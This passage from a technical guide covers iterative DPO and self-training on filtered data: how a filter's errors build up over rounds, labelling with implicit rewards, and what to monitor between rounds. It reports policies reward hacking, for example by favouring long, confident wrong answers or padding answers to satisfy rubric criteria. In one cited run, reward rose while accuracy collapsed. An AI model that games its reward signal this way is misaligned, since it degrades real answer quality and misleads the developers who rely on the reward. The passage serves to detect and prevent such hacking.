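| One stage of DPO instead of three | 59.3 |

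The gate and the limit on reuse made the clearest difference. Among pairs that met the minimum margin, picking those with the largest margins was barely better than picking at random. This supports setting a moderate minimum margin and doing little further selection.

### How a fixed filter's errors accumulate

Dividing the data into three stages and updating the reference model after each one helped in this case. Many developers also sample new answers from the updated policy before each round. If the filter stays the same, its systematic errors have more effect with every round.

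Suppose half of a policy's answers are correct, 15% are long, confident and wrong, and 35% are wrong in other ways. A reward model accepts 90% of the correct answers, all the long, confident mistakes and none of the other wrong answers. In a simple model of training, the next policy produces each kind of answer in proportion to its share of the accepted answers.

| Rounds completed | Correct answers | Answers the filter accepts |
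|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 60.0% |
| 1 | 75% | 92.5% |
| 5 | 66% | 93.4% |
| 10 | 54% | 94.6% |
| 20 | 29% | 97.1% |

The first round removes the mistakes that the filter can detect. After that, the filter accepts long, confident mistakes slightly more often than correct answers, and their share grows by the same ratio each round. The acceptance rate keeps rising while accuracy falls.

If the filter accepted a random 30% of all wrong answers, its φ and ψ would be identical. Accuracy would also be 75% after one round, but it would then rise to 90% and 96% over the next two. A developer therefore can't tell from one successful round which kind of filter is in use.

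### Theory of repeated training on filtered data

The same pattern of early gains followed by a decline appears in the linear regression model of Yi and colleagues. A model with parameters θ generates data, a filter accepts or rejects each example, and a new model trains only on the accepted ones. The filter accepts examples that are close enough to the predictions of its own parameters, θ_c, which may differ from the true parameters θ*. Let D_k be the expected squared distance between the model's parameters and θ_c after k rounds. Then

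$$D_k \le \rho^{2k} D_0 + p\sigma^2\left(\frac{\rho}{n_{k-1}} + \frac{\rho^3}{n_{k-2}} + \dots + \frac{\rho^{2k-1}}{n_0}\right),$$

where ρ is a constant below 1, p is the number of parameters, σ² is the noise in the data and each n is the number of accepted examples per parameter in one round. The first term shrinks with every round. The second comes from random sampling and vanishes if the datasets keep growing. The model therefore converges to θ_c, which is what the filter knows, and not to the truth.

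The first model learned from limited real data, so its parameters contain random errors. The early gains come from filtering out many of the examples that reflect those errors. With an unbiased filter, the model keeps improving. With a slightly biased filter, the improvement stops and may reverse, and with a strongly biased one, repeated training makes the model worse. A stricter filter moves the model to θ_c faster but doesn't change the end point.

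In a one-parameter example, suppose the true value is 0, the filter's value is 1 and the starting model's value is −2. If each round closes 20% of the remaining distance to the filter's value, the model reaches 0.02 after five rounds, very close to the true value. After ten rounds it reaches 0.68.

Yi and colleagues also tested the prediction on handwritten digits. They trained an image generator on 500 real images, then retrained it for 40 rounds on the best 10% of its own images, as scored by a separate classifier. It reached 21.2 on a measure of image quality where lower is better, compared with 17.6 for a generator trained on all 60,000 real images. With weaker classifiers, the generator stopped improving early or got worse. Summaries from a small language model also improved at first and then levelled off, but the filter in that test compared each summary with a human-written one.

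In Sheen and Zhou's regression model, whether an exact filter helps depends on the starting model's error, the random noise in the answers it generates, and the filter's tolerance (the largest error it accepts). The table covers training that updates all the parameters.

| Order of size | Effect of filtering |
|---|---|
| Tolerance above the model's error | Helps if the tolerance is also well below the noise |
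| Noise, then model's error, then tolerance | Helps most |
| Model's error, then noise, then tolerance | Reduces the inherited error, but leaves few and unrepresentative examples |
| Model's error, then tolerance, then noise | Little or no help |

In the first three cases, filtering multiplies the inherited squared error by roughly the fourth power of the ratio of tolerance to noise. With enough accepted examples, a tolerance of half the noise would reduce that error to about a sixteenth of its inherited value.

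Noise helps because it lets the model sometimes answer correctly by chance on questions it usually gets wrong. Without noise, the filter can keep only examples that the model already gets right, and the model learns little from training on those. Sheen and Zhou compare the noise to a language model's sampling temperature. Too much noise is harmful, however. In an experiment on rating the similarity of sentences, intermediate levels of noise and filter strictness gave the lowest error.

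Repeating the process with a strict enough filter shrinks the initial error by a constant factor per round, down to a floor set by the sample size. With a loose filter, the minimum number of rounds for a given reduction in error grows with the square of tolerance divided by noise. These results assume an exact filter, so they don't account for the bias that Yi and colleagues study.

### Labelling with the policy's own implicit reward

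A policy that has been through DPO already contains a scorer, the implicit reward from the DPO derivation. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Bootstrapping Language Models with DPO Implicit Rewards*, use it to label new pairs in a method called DICE. The score of an answer is

$$\beta \log \frac{\pi_{t-1}(y \mid x)}{\pi_{t-2}(y \mid x)} - \alpha\,\lvert y\rvert,$$

where π_{t−1} is the current policy, π_{t−2} is the version before it and |y| is the answer's length in characters. An answer scores highly if the last round of training made it more probable. The policy writes 16 answers per prompt, and the method pairs the highest-scoring with the lowest.

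The length penalty was necessary because the implicit reward without it favoured long answers. In the first round, chosen answers were on average 1,031 characters longer than rejected ones. The researchers searched for the α that brought this average difference closest to zero, which reduced it to 21 characters.

They also mix in pairs from the original preference dataset so that the policy doesn't forget what it learned from them. They describe this as replaying human preference data, but their experiments used UltraFeedback, whose labels come from a language model. An even mix of new and original pairs worked best.

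The table gives length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2 after one and two rounds.

| Training | Zephyr 7B | Llama 3 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Before | 12.7 | 18.2 |
| More DPO on the old pairs | 13.4, then 5.0 | 20.2, then 21.0 |
| New pairs labelled by the policy as a prompted judge | 15.4, then 14.1 | 20.3, then 21.8 |
| DICE | 19.0, then 20.7 | 25.1, then 27.6 |

Much of DICE's advantage comes from the length penalty. Without it, Zephyr scored 15.9 after one round, close to the result with the prompted judge. With the penalty, replay made almost no difference in that round.

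On 500 pairs of Zephyr's answers, the implicit reward agreed with GPT-4o 69.8% of the time. A reward model trained from the same starting model on the same data agreed 62.4% of the time, and one trained on 555,000 pairs agreed 65.6%. A policy's own scores can therefore be competitive with a separate reward model's on the policy's own answers, despite the risk of shared bias. But Chen and colleagues saw no further improvement after three rounds, as the theory predicts when no new information enters the loop.

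Self-evolved reward learning repeats the loop on the reward model, which labels new pairs, keeps the labels it is most confident about and trains on them. This can reduce random errors, but selecting by confidence does little to remove systematic ones. For the pencil question, the label with the largest margin is F over H, so retraining would reinforce the preference for long, confident answers. Tu and colleagues reduced this risk by using a separate language model and an answer check to supply the new labels in each round.

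### When the rubric and overall quality diverge

Replacing a weak judge with a strong one can slow the accumulation of errors. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* measures this by having a panel of three stronger models check the criteria that the policy has newly learned to satisfy, according to the training judge. On medical questions, the share of these criteria that the whole panel rejected rose from 39% to 65% during training with the weak judge, but stayed between 15% and 21% with the strong one.

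On HealthBench, a separate medical test, the policy trained with the weak judge peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450. The policy trained with the strong judge was still improving when training ended.

However, a strong judge can't repair an incomplete rubric. In another comparison, judges that used the rubric preferred the policy trained with the strong judge, while judges without a rubric preferred the original model, on 78.4% of prompts according to *Checking the Checkers*. The trained policy's answers were more complete, but *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* reports declines in factual correctness, conciseness, relevance and overall quality.

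This probably happens because most criteria reward an answer for containing something. A policy can satisfy more of them by adding claims, and the rubric may not penalise false or irrelevant ones. The evidence for this explanation is correlational. A developer can add criteria with negative weights for unsupported claims and padding, and have some answers judged without the rubric after every round.

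*Rubric Dropout* (2026) proposes leaving out a random part of the rubric at each training step, so that a template that satisfies certain criteria earns rewards less reliably. This may discourage shortcuts, but it can't add a criterion that the full rubric lacks.

The study of rubric hacking also offers a stopping signal that needs no outside judge. The policy writes answers with the rubric in its prompt, and the developer computes

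$$\Delta = \text{average}\big[\ell_{\text{without rubric}} - \ell_{\text{with rubric}}\big],$$

where ℓ is the policy's average log-probability per token for the same answer under each prompt. If ℓ is −0.55 without the rubric and −0.40 with it, Δ is −0.15. The gap moves towards zero as the policy learns to write such answers without seeing the rubric. In all four training runs, Δ peaked within 100 steps of the panel's highest reward. The training judge's reward peaked at or near the end of every run, so it gave no warning. Since the panel's reward also depends on the rubric, Δ can't detect faults in the rubric itself.

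### What to monitor in each round

A developer needs to keep a set of prompts out of training and get gold labels for the policy's new answers to them in each round. Two hundred labels measure accuracy to within about seven percentage points, so confirming a small change takes more labels or several rounds.

| Sign | Likely cause | What to change |
|---|---|---|
| Reward rises while gold accuracy is flat or falls | The policy is learning the filter's errors | Return to the last policy that improved; add a rule for the most common accepted mistake, or retrain the reward model on new gold labels |
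| Answers get longer without getting better | The filter favours length | Penalise length when scoring, or balance the lengths of chosen and rejected answers |
| Answers to the same prompt become alike | The policy has narrowed, or the prompts are too easy | Raise the sampling temperature, add harder prompts and mix in earlier data |
| The two filters disagree more or less often | At least one filter's error rates have changed | Read a sample of disagreements and repeat the audit before making more pairs |

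The first sign can appear quickly in online training. When Tao and colleagues trained on hard-to-check problems with only the reward model, the average reward rose from below 5 to over 30 within 100 steps. Accuracy on MATH500 fell from about 75% at step 50 to below 20% at step 100 and was close to zero by step 150. With DPO, developers have time to run an audit between rounds, but the audit helps only if they are prepared to discard a round.

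Automated monitoring can supplement the gold labels. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a testbed in which researchers plant a known bias in the judge and an automated system looks for signs of hacking in the policy's answers. A developer could test a monitoring process the same way before a long run, for example by adding a small bonus for a certain phrase and counting the rounds until anyone notices.

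Some monitoring measures are harder to interpret. A fall in the number of distinct answers is desirable if the policy has converged on the correct one, so diversity should be measured among wrong answers and on open-ended prompts. A higher acceptance rate can mean that the policy has improved or that it exploits a weakness in the filter.

The disagreement rate helps to separate these two cases. The rule and reward model from the review example disagree on 34% of correct answers and 31% of wrong ones. If their error rates stay the same, the overall rate must remain between 31% and 34%, however much the policy improves. A rise to 45% would mean the policy has started to write answers that at least one filter handles differently than before. If most of the new disagreements are correct answers in an unfamiliar notation, the developer should fix the checker, but if most are wrong answers with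 high scores, the developer should replace or retrain the reward model before the next round.
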